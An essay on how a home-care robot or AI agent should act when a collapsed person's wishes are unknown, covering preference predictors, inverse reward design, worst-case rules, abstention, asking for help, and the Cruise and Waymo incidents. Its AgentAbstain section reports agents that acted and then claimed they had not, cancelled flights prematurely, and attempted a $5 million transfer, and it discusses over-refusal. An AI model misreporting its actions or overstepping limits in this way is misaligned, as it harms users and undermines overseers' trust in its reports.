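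The resident on the kitchen floor is an example of this second case. A model fine-tuned on the resident's 40 refusals of a doctor would probably produce another refusal, in the resident's style. This refusal would sound more convincing than the record but contain no more information about emergencies.

Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever instead. It would search the records by meaning as well as by exact words and pick out passages relevant to the decision. It would present these verbatim with their date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The next of kin and the clinicians would then decide, and they would know if the search had found nothing.

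Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's paper came out, so they were answering earlier critics. They concede that language models are sensitive to the wording of a question, but point out that people are too, and see no reason in principle why better methods couldn't reduce the problem. They also cite a study in which a model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. They regard the question as empirical and would settle it by building a P4 and comparing it with human surrogates.

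Marchegiani doesn't accept the interview study as support, because the researchers put each interview directly into the model's prompt without fine-tuning, and years of emails would be too long to fit in a prompt. This is a fair objection to the P4 as Earp and colleagues first described it, but a weaker one to personal prediction in general, since a system could retrieve the relevant passages and give only those to the model.

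The dilemma is also weaker where the evidence is relevant but scattered. Suppose a patient's emails contain ten remarks about independence, hospitals and an uncle's last years, and each is 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse life support as from someone who would accept it. No single remark would settle the question for a relative reading them. But if the remarks are statistically independent, together they shift the odds towards refusal by a factor of about 58. A model could combine them better than a tired family could, so it could help even a family that had read the same emails.

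But finding out that such remarks are 1.5 times as likely takes data on other people. Marchegiani could fairly say that this brings back the population-level correlations that the P4 was supposed to avoid. The remarks may also not be independent if the patient made all ten in the month after the uncle died, and a fine-tuned model's answers don't indicate whether it accounts for this. So the dilemma seems to me a stronger argument about respecting the patient than about accuracy. Someone who mainly wants the prediction to be right has reason to keep testing these models, provided that each answer comes with the passages behind it.

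Earp and colleagues also mention a suggestion by other ethicists that would avoid much of the dispute. A P4 could draft an advance directive while the patient is still well enough to correct and approve it. The patient's approval would turn the prediction into an instruction. Funer and Hempeler want developers to put at least as much effort into helping people state their wishes as into predicting them. For the home robot, this would mean drafting a page about emergencies from what it knows of the resident, leaving most of it blank for lack of information, and going through it with the resident before an emergency happens.

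## Cautious defaults when the preference is unknown

Many residents will never go through such a page with their robot, so designers must decide what the robot should do when it finds one of them on the floor. One answer is a cautious default, an act fixed in advance for cases where the person's preference is unknown. A robot with a cautious default tries to limit the harm if it has the preference wrong, whereas a robot using a prior does what seems best given how likely each preference is.

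It isn't obvious which act is the cautious one. "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) presents a method that makes a robot avoid anything its designer forgot to consider. This is sensible when the designer forgot about lava, but it can also make a household robot leave a resident who needs help lying on the kitchen floor.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that rewards short routes and scores dirt above grass. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. The score her function gives lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight into it.

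The researchers propose that the robot should treat Alice's function, which they call the proxy, as evidence about what she wants. The proxy is evidence only about the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. If it makes the robot behave well there, Alice has no reason to change it, whatever it implies about other places. The robot therefore assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by her true reward. Bayes' rule then gives

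P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate set of weights for the true reward, and f counts features, such as steps on grass, along the path the robot takes in the training environment when it follows the proxy. β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy she could have written, so a candidate gains probability only if her proxy does better than the alternatives would have.

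The whole method works like this:

1. Work out how the robot would behave on the training map if it followed Alice's proxy.
2. For each candidate true reward, calculate how good that behaviour is compared with what other proxies would have produced.
3. Use the result to update the prior, which gives a posterior over true rewards.
4. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior.
5. In the new environment, choose the path whose lowest score under any function in the sample is as high as possible.

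Comparing proxies takes a lot of computation because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one. As a shortcut, it can treat the path from step 1 as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and then run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

No path on the training map touches lava, so the proxy gives as little evidence about the weight on lava as the 40 refusals gave about survival. Planning for the worst case matters because averaging would ignore this uncertainty. Suppose the sample contains three reward functions, which score a square of lava at −20, 0 and +20, and a route through one such square saves six steps that would each score −1. The average score for lava is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. If lava scores −20, the shortcut is 14 points worse than the detour, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

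### The Lavaland test

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured how often the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate sensor for each kind of terrain, including lava. In another, two sets of sensors gave matching readings for everything on the training map, but lava registered as the target on one set and as grass on the other. In these simple cases, a robot using the new method reliably avoided lava, while one that followed the proxy literally often didn't. With the conflicting sensors, the new method led the robot to the target that both sets identified.

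The harder versions had no lava sensor. Each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and Alice forgot that lava might exist. When her proxy was a simple weighted sum fitted to examples of the familiar terrains, the results were similar to those in the simple cases. When it relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse, because the classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one square of lava for the target. A home robot is likely to have this problem too, since a classifier whose only categories are sleeping, sitting and walking has to label a stroke as one of them.

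The researchers acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case "also avoids potentially good things, like a giant pot of gold". If the robot has never called an ambulance, an ambulance is as unfamiliar to it as lava. Whether it avoids calling one depends on a detail they discuss in an appendix.

### A worst case needs a reference point

Adding the same constant to every option's reward doesn't change which option is best under a given reward function, so the zero point is arbitrary. A robot that maximises expected reward makes the same choice even if a different constant is added under each candidate function. But a worst-case planner compares rewards across functions, so these constants can change its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a choice between two acts, with the rewards shifted so that one act always gets zero. The planner will then choose that act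 unless the other is better under every function in the sample.

In the resident's case, suppose an unwanted rescue is a loss of 30 and leaving someone who wanted to be rescued is a loss of 100.

| | The resident wants rescue | The resident rejects rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 0 | 30 |
| Leave the resident alone | 100 | 0 |

These losses compare each act with the better act under the same hypothesis. If we instead compare each act with leaving the resident alone, calling an ambulance scores +100 if the resident wants rescue and −30 if not, while leaving the resident alone scores zero either way. The worst-case rule now selects leaving the resident alone instead of calling an ambulance, even though the preferences are the same.

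| What counts as zero | Worst score for calling | Worst score for leaving | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the resident alone | −30 | 0 | Leaves |
| Calling an ambulance | 0 | −100 | Calls |
| The better act under each hypothesis | −30 | −100 | Calls |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for measuring reward. If the starting state counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If average behaviour on the training map counts as zero, the robot tries to repeat that behaviour. The third method compares each path with the other paths available under the same reward function.

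If the resident's robot stays put, it leaves the resident alone. Carrying on as usual does the same, since the robot has never called a doctor. If it instead compares the available acts under each hypothesis, it gets almost exactly the last row of the table, so it calls a doctor. In Lavaland, using average training behaviour as the reference point worked best. The researchers suggest this was because the test maps still offered paths much like those on the training map, and they expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. A collapse is about as unlike the training data as anything the robot will meet, so the Lavaland result is a poor guide here.

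### The worst case over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli build the reference point into their rule. They don't assume any probabilities over the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the data. The system chooses the act x that minimises

max L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. When the task is to plan in a new environment, L is the best total reward anyone could get there under r, minus the reward that x gets. This counts the best act under each reward function as zero, so if the feasible set contains only our two hypotheses, the robot calls the ambulance.

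The loss that remains in the worst case, even after the best choice, is what Lazzati and Metelli call the uninformativeness of the data for the task. For the resident it is 30 before the robot has seen any refusals, 30 after 40 of them, and 30 after 4,000. A clear answer to a question about emergencies would cut it to zero. (Their theory also allows random choices. A robot that called with a probability of 77% would have a worst expected loss of only 23, though few people would want a robot to settle the matter with a weighted coin.)

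A simulated road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it illustrates the measure. The system has to estimate how strongly Alice prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true strength is 0.39, but after six pieces of evidence the feasible set still allows anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the evidence doesn't show which policy she prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward function from the set could give an error of up to 1.64.

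Knowing that the data are inadequate is valuable, and most methods don't reveal it. But a worst-case rule is only as sensible as the set of reward functions it covers. The 40 refusals are also consistent with a resident for whom rescue would be a loss of 100, or 1,000. If we add a reward function with a loss of 100 to the set, both acts have a worst case of 100 and the rule no longer favours either. It favoured calling only because we had already decided, with no support from the resident's record, that an unwanted rescue is less than a third as bad as an unwanted abandonment.

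### Penalties for uncertain rewards

Developers of language models use similar ideas to stop a model from exploiting mistakes in its reward model. They train several reward models and lower the score of any output on which the models disagree. Some take the lowest score, while others take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from one formula:

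penalised reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can make the distribution of rewards worse, but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reward models' estimates. When β is very large, the penalty deters the adversary from changing anything, so the result is the plain average. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the average minus variance/(2β).

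Suppose 20 reward models score calling an ambulance for the resident, on a scale where leaving the resident alone scores zero. Nineteen give +100 and one gives −30, so the average is 93.5.

| β | Full formula | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76 | 85 |
| 5 | −15 | 9 |
| 1 | −27 | −329 |

When β is 5, the two versions lead to opposite acts. When β is 1, the bell-curve version gives a score far below the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the bell-curve version as a default for small groups of models, because a handful of scores isn't enough to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the estimate of the variance is typically off by about 71%.

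Under the full formula, the robot leaves the resident on the floor whenever β is below about 10, although calling is much better than leaving under 19 of the 20 models. This is another effect of the reference point. If calling counted as zero instead, the formula would penalise leaving, and the robot would call at any value of β.

Disagreement is also a poor measure of ignorance when all the models learned from the same data. Hahami and colleagues stress that penalizing variance helps only if the variance reflects real uncertainty. If none of the training comparisons involves survival, and every model is trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, all 20 could give survival zero weight, so the variance and the penalty based on it would both be zero.

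### Abstaining when the situation is unfamiliar

A system can also decline to act when a situation is too unlike anything it has seen. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), the system has a policy that works well in familiar conditions. For each new input, it either follows the policy or abstains. Following the policy can earn at most 1 point but can lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0.

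Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary in a setting where an input's distance from a fixed point measures how unfamiliar it is, and the reward can't change faster than some known rate as that distance grows. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, a system that always acts on the first input, as many standard algorithms do, can have an infinite expected loss.

They also prove that caution isn't always enough. If every input is very unfamiliar, the system can't find out whether acting is good without risking disaster, and it learns nothing by abstaining. In that case, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall shrinks to zero.

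Their own algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar inputs and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the inputs into small regions and acts in each one until the evidence shows that this does harm. The average shortfall then shrinks towards zero as long as the inputs keep coming from the same distribution, but it shrinks quickly only when a few numbers can describe a situation. If one number is enough, the main term of the bound on the total shortfall over T decisions grows roughly as T^0.67. If it takes 50, the term grows roughly as T^0.98, which is little better than losing the same amount on every decision.

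This is a reasonable model of a surgical robot that can stop and leave the patient no worse off, but not of the kitchen, where abstaining can lose 100.

### Whether agents know when not to act

AI agents don't reliably recognise when they should stop, even when stopping is safe. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks that required software tools. In one version of each task, the agent had everything it needed. The other version differed in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or a broken tool, that meant the agent should refuse or ask for clarification instead of acting. An agent scored on a pair only if it got both versions right, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

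The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have held back. The tests covered models available by May 2026, so newer ones may do better. But being good at tasks didn't make models more restrained. Within each model, getting the first version of a task right was, if anything, associated with failing the second.

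Agents acted and then claimed they hadn't in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which they should have abstained. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them.

The agents were also no more careful when their actions would change something. They refused in 63% of cases where the task was to change something and 62% where it was only to report something. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen it, so better detection wouldn't have prevented most of them.

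The benchmark penalises needless refusals, which makes it much better than a test of caution alone. But whenever an important detail is missing, the benchmark treats withholding the action as correct. An agent trained to do well on such tasks might learn that missing information is a reason to stop. If the agent doesn't know whether a dying person wants help, stopping may be the worst thing it can do.

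### Inaction is also a choice

The main difficulty with cautious defaults in emergencies is that doing nothing is also a choice, and the same difficulty arises with priors. Once the resident's heart has stopped, a robot that waits for more certainty has in practice chosen to let the resident die.

With losses of 30 and 100, the worst case is 30 if the robot calls and 100 if it doesn't, so the worst-case rule favours calling. If p is the probability that the resident wants rescue, the expected losses are

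Calling: 30 × (1 − p)

Leaving: 100 × p

Calling is better whenever p is above 30/130, or about 23%. At the designers' odds of 19 to 1, the expected loss is 1.5 for calling and 95 for leaving. Even in the Swiss survey, where only 65% of older people wanted resuscitation, p would be well above the threshold.

The threshold depends on the two losses, and people can reasonably disagree about them. One argument for treating abandonment as worse is that a person who wakes up in hospital can refuse further treatment, while nobody can reverse a death. The argument doesn't apply to a patient who survives with severe brain damage and can no longer refuse treatment. If the two mistakes were equally bad, rescue would still be the better default at the 65% found in the Swiss survey, but leaving the person alone would be narrowly better at the 49% estimated for people who knew the true odds of survival.

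The worst-case rule and expected loss can also disagree. Suppose the losses are reversed, so that an unwanted rescue is a loss of 100 and an unwanted abandonment is a loss of 30. The worst-case rule now favours leaving the resident alone, however likely they are to want help. Expected loss favours calling if p is above 77%, and odds of 19 to 1 put p at 95%.

Ignoring probabilities is a particular problem when the robot has good evidence. In the earlier example, a signed refusal moved the odds to about 526 to 1 against the resident wanting rescue. With the original losses, a robot that guards against every hypothesis would still call the ambulance, because the resident might have changed their mind.

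Inverse reward design takes the worst case over a sample from the posterior, so it may leave out very unlikely hypotheses, but the robot's choice then depends on the sample size. With 100 draws, there is a 17% chance that the resident wants rescue in at least one of them, and with 1,000 draws the chance is 85%. An engineer who increased the sample size to make the calculation more accurate would also make the robot much more likely to override signed refusals.

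I think expected loss is the better rule for the resident, because the designers have to state their assumptions about p and the two losses to use it. The worst-case rule is more useful when nobody can defend even a rough value of p. In the original example, both rules lead to calling the ambulance, so the designers don't have to choose between them.

### The Cruise collision

The right default also depends on recognising the situation. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but still hit her. According to the California DMV (2023), the state's vehicle regulator, the taxi stopped completely and then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

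Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal safety regulator, explains that the company had designed the software to minimise risk after a collision. The car would often pull over out of traffic, but in other cases it would stay still, depending on factors such as where it had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. On October 2, the software wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. An engineering firm that Cruise hired reached the same conclusion, and also found that an error in the taxi's map had contributed, because the map didn't show that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

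Pulling over is a sensible default after most collisions, since a stopped car can cause another crash. It was disastrous here because the software had missed that a person was under the car. The person's preference was clear, since anyone under a car wants it to stay still.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would take at least 1,000 years to cover that distance. But the recall covered 950 driverless systems. If each had driven 50,000 miles a year, such a collision could have happened in the fleet between about once every two years and about five times a year. Cruise's review took about three weeks, partly because the circumstances were rare.

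Cruise then changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in the same situation. The fix was never tested for long on driverless taxis. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company had stopped operating by January 2025, when the federal regulator closed its investigation.

Machines should not always stop when something unusual happens. Staying still would have spared the pedestrian further injury, but it is the dangerous option in the resident's kitchen, and it can block a road that an ambulance needs. (The next section describes the trouble that stopped Waymo taxis caused in 2025.)

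### Defaults that developers write down

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes between misunderstanding what a user wants and making a mistake while carrying it out (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid misunderstandings, the model should identify which actions depend heavily on its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions where appropriate. To limit the damage from mistakes, it should take measures such as controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty.

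OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent often has to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. This is good advice for an agent that is booking a flight or deleting files, and the agents that cancelled flights too early would have done better to follow it. It helps less with the resident, who can't answer questions. If side effects are whatever the robot changes, doing nothing becomes the baseline, so calling an ambulance counts as a large side effect, while a death the robot fails to prevent may not count at all.

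Anthropic writes such defaults differently. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but allows that clear rules make more sense when errors would be very serious. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's introduction to the document, explains that rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test. Anthropic therefore keeps some "hard constraints", which forbid certain especially high-stakes behaviour altogether. It also warns that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, as Cruise's did.

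*Claude's constitution* applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A model that runs a home-care robot could well be among them, so its developer might have to write separate defaults for emergencies.

Hard constraints couldn't fill the gap left by an unknown preference, because a model can obey any list of forbidden acts by doing nothing. A useful default for a resident's robot would have to require action, such as calling an ambulance for anyone who is unresponsive and hasn't refused this help in advance. The rule would still fail if the robot thought a collapsed resident was asleep.

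## Asking a person before acting

A robot that doesn't know what a resident wants could ask someone who does, which researchers call a clarification request. When that person is in the room and nothing is urgent, asking usually works better than relying on a prior or a cautious default, because the robot gets an answer instead of guessing the preference.

Asking can also let a system learn safely where trial and error would be disastrous, and there are proofs of how well this can work. But the proofs assume that someone is always there to answer, which is a poor assumption in an emergency.

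### Heaven or Hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start from a problem that no learner can solve alone, which they call "Heaven or Hell". In effect, an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and it can never come back. An agent that picks at random has a 50% chance of getting the low reward forever. No other rule is safe either, because a rule that picks the right door would pick the wrong one if the doors were swapped.

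Most work in learning theory avoids the problem by assumption. Some researchers reset the agent at intervals, or assume that it can always return to where it was. Others judge an agent only by how well it does from its current situation. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because every act there is equally bad. Designers can also tell the agent in advance which acts are catastrophic, much as a resident might leave written instructions.

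Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor. At any step, the agent can ask for help, and the mentor shows what they would do in that situation. The agent never observes its reward, so it learns only from these answers. Its regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the total the agent earns. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, because the agent only aims to do nearly as well as the mentor.

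An agent that asked at every step would match the mentor but would never become useful by itself. To ask less often, it has to apply old answers to new situations, which requires an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here μ(s, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after act a in situation s, m(s) is the mentor's act in s, and L is a constant. If s and s′ are similar, copying in s what the mentor did in s′ is almost as safe as asking again.

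Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on two X-rays, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to put the two spots far apart. A home robot has the same difficulty, because a resident asleep on the sofa and one unconscious there may look almost identical on its camera.

At each step, the agent follows this rule:

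1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an act, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that act.
3. If even that situation is further away than a set distance, the agent asks, and does what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed act. It also asks at random now and then, so that the algorithm keeps learning.

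In the second step, the robot looks for a precedent for the particular act. Before leaving the resident on the floor, it needs a similar case in which the mentor left someone alone. The 40 colds are not similar, so the robot would ask. This is much better than relying on the 95% prediction of a refusal that came from penalising large weights, because the robot treats its lack of data as a reason to get help.

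### The guarantee and its price

Plaut and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithms, the regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of decisions and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The exponent is always below 1, so over a long enough run the average regret and the proportion of decisions that need a question both shrink towards zero. This may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown and unbounded environment where some errors are permanent.

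The number of questions depends heavily on n. The table ignores constants as well as logarithms.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Exponent | Decisions that need a question, in a run of a million | Length of run at which this falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 0.95 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 50 | 0.99 | 87% | 10²⁰⁴ |

The agent has to ask so often because it needs a familiar case near every situation it might meet. If ten evenly spaced cases cover a line, covering a ten-dimensional space at the same spacing takes ten billion. The abstaining algorithm in the previous section had the same weakness.

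These figures are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting the agent with existing data would help a good deal, since it would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. That is plausible for driving or surgery, but there are no existing data on one resident's wishes about emergencies.

### Must an agent keep asking forever?

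*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Plaut and others as proof that agents must ask in a roughly constant proportion of decisions (a linear rate) or risk catastrophe. The earlier result applies even to agents that can generalise from similar situations, but it has an important exception.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider agents that ask a mentor about an ever smaller proportion of their decisions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, they prove that for any such agent, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 100% as the run gets longer, even if local generalization holds and the mentor never makes a mistake.

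A numerical version of their construction shows why. Suppose each situation is a point on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two acts is perfectly safe. The other act carries a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section, falling to zero at the edges, so the danger never changes abruptly.

An agent that makes a million decisions and asks 100 questions can know the safe act in at most 100 sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Each mistake carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but half a million mistakes add up to about 12 expected catastrophes. The agent therefore has only about 4 chances in a million of avoiding them all, while the mentor would certainly avoid them.

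However, the agent can ask less and less if the mentor's behaviour also follows a fairly simple pattern. More exactly, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The 10,000 coin tosses don't meet this condition because they follow no pattern. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that simplicity isn't enough without similarity.

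So an agent has to keep asking unless safe behaviour is both smooth and simple. A resident who accepts treatment whenever the chance of recovery is above some cut-off has simple wishes in this sense. If the resident also has particular views about ventilators, transfusions and nursing homes, the robot would have to ask more questions about those subjects to learn them.

### What emergencies take away

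The resident is the obvious mentor for a home robot and can answer everyday questions, such as what to make for lunch, but may be unable to answer after a collapse. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and are interested in ways to learn cautiously without one. In their 2024 paper, they suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system for that purpose.

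The person who answers the telephone might not know what the resident wants. The agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor is a daughter who would be wrong about her parent's wishes a third of the time, a robot that learned to copy her perfectly would also be wrong a third of the time.

The mathematical model also leaves out delay, because the agent asks, sees what the mentor does and chooses its own action within a single step. For the person on the kitchen floor, every minute spent waiting for a reply may reduce the chance of survival.

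Even a perfect mentor can't help a robot that doesn't detect when it should ask. The algorithm relies on a perfect measure of how different two situations are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, a major open problem. The Cruise taxi's software, for example, treated a person under the car as an ordinary side impact.

### What an answer is worth

Whether the robot should wait for an answer depends on how good the answer will be and how long it will take. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the resident wants rescue, and that the losses are the same as in the previous section, 30 for an unwanted rescue and 100 for leaving someone who wanted one. Leaving the resident alone then has an expected loss of 0.7 × 100 = 70, and calling an ambulance has an expected loss of 0.3 × 30 = 9, so a robot that doesn't ask should call an ambulance.

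A perfect answer would remove that loss. Suppose each minute of delay adds a loss of 2 if the resident wants rescue and nothing otherwise, so that waiting t minutes adds an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 × t = 1.4t. The perfect answer is worth waiting for only if 1.4t is less than 9, so the wait must be shorter than about 6.4 minutes.

The limit is much shorter if the robot is already fairly sure. At the designers' original odds of 19 to 1, calling at once has an expected loss of only 1.5, so even a perfect answer is worth a wait of only 47 seconds. The limit also falls if delay is more harmful. If the loss from delay is 10 a minute and there is a 70% chance that the resident wants rescue, the limit is about 77 seconds.

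Now suppose the robot telephones the resident's daughter, who is right 68% of the time whichever way her parent feels, about as accurate as surrogates are on average. If she says that her parent would want an ambulance, the robot calls one, as it would have done anyway. If she says that her parent would refuse, the probability that the resident wants rescue becomes

(0.7 × 0.32) / (0.7 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.68) ≈ 52%

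Calling is still better whenever this probability is above 23%, so the robot should call regardless of her answer and has no reason to wait for it.

For a refusal to change the decision, the daughter's accuracy a has to satisfy

100 × 0.7 × (1 − a) < 30 × 0.3 × a

This requires a to be above 70/79, or about 89%.

| Accuracy of the answer | Expected loss if the answer is instant | Longest wait worth accepting |
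|---|---|---|
| 68% | 9.0 | None |
| 90% | 7.9 | 0.8 minutes |
| 95% | 4.0 | 3.6 minutes |
| 100% | 0 | 6.4 minutes |

The 89% figure assumes that the daughter is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. Suppose instead that she reports a refusal only when she has seen one in writing. She might miss half of all real refusals but report one only 2% of the time when there was none. She would be right only about 84% of the time overall. But if she reported a refusal, the probability that the resident wants rescue would fall to about 9%, and the robot should leave the resident alone. Her answer would be worth waiting about 2.2 minutes for.

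The value of asking therefore depends heavily on which question the robot chooses. It could be worth asking "Has your mother signed anything refusing treatment?" when it isn't worth asking "What would your mother want?"

The robot also has to allow for getting no reply. Suppose the daughter always knows the right answer but might not pick up, and the robot waits three minutes before it acts. The wait adds 4.2 to the loss on average, and an answer reduces the loss by 9. The robot should act at once unless there is at least a 47% chance that she will answer.

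### Starting the rescue while asking

The robot can often act and ask at the same time. It can call an ambulance immediately, telephone the daughter while the ambulance is on its way, and cancel if she reports a signed refusal. A resident who wants rescue then loses no time. If an unwanted ambulance that turns back is a loss of 1 instead of 30, a perfect answer that comes before the ambulance arrives reduces the expected loss from 9 to 0.3.

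This avoids the harm of delay, but the person's answer still has to be accurate. If someone who is right 68% of the time says the resident doesn't want the ambulance, cancelling it would be a mistake, because there is still a 52% chance that the resident does.

The plan also works only while the rescue is reversible. Paramedics may start resuscitation as soon as they arrive, and for a resident who dreads surviving with brain damage, most of the harm comes from resuscitation. An ambulance on its way to one home also can't go to another. This usually matters little, but it would matter a lot after an earthquake, when thousands of robots might call at once.

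### The San Francisco blackout

A fleet of driverless taxis ran into trouble when it sent people too many questions at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) describes how Waymo's taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing.

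Waymo gives its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many requests came in within a short time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for a reply, adding to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

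Waymo reported in a filing to California's utilities commission that it suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. During the worst of the outage, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars.

Waymo told a City Hall hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars around the world, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Its fleet has more than 2,500 cars, so there is one person for roughly every 36. This is plenty if the cars need help only occasionally and at different times.

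Staff who can keep up with questions at normal times can quickly fall behind in an emergency. Suppose 70 people answer questions, and each question takes a minute. They can keep up if 60 questions arrive each minute, but if a blackout raises this to 100, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 questions are waiting, and a new one will take about 13 minutes to reach the front, which is twice as long as a perfect answer was worth waiting for in the resident's case.

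Bad management of the queue can make the delays worse. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry often lacks good systems for deciding which requests to handle first. Some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so workers may have needed to free particular cars before the rest could move. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

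An emergency that makes a system ask a person for help can also prevent the answer from reaching it. CBS News reports that the cellular network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Waymo's explanation does not include this. If the report is right, extra staff would not have helped those cars.

The delays affected other people's emergencies too. San Francisco told the commission about three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, and about long waits for 911 dispatchers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative acknowledged "a small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. A stopped taxi is usually safe for its passenger but may endanger someone waiting for a fire engine on the same street.

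Afterwards, Waymo began to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, which reduced the number of questions they asked. This was sensible because the right way to cross a dark intersection doesn't depend on who is in the car. It would be harder to reduce the questions home robots ask in a heat wave. Knowing about the heat would help them recognise heatstroke, but they would still need to find out what each resident wanted.

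Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would help, but a company that staffs for the average number of questions will have too few people in an emergency, when many systems need help at once.

### When many agents share one person

The same problem exists on a smaller scale when one person supervises several AI agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents that each lack one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search its records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

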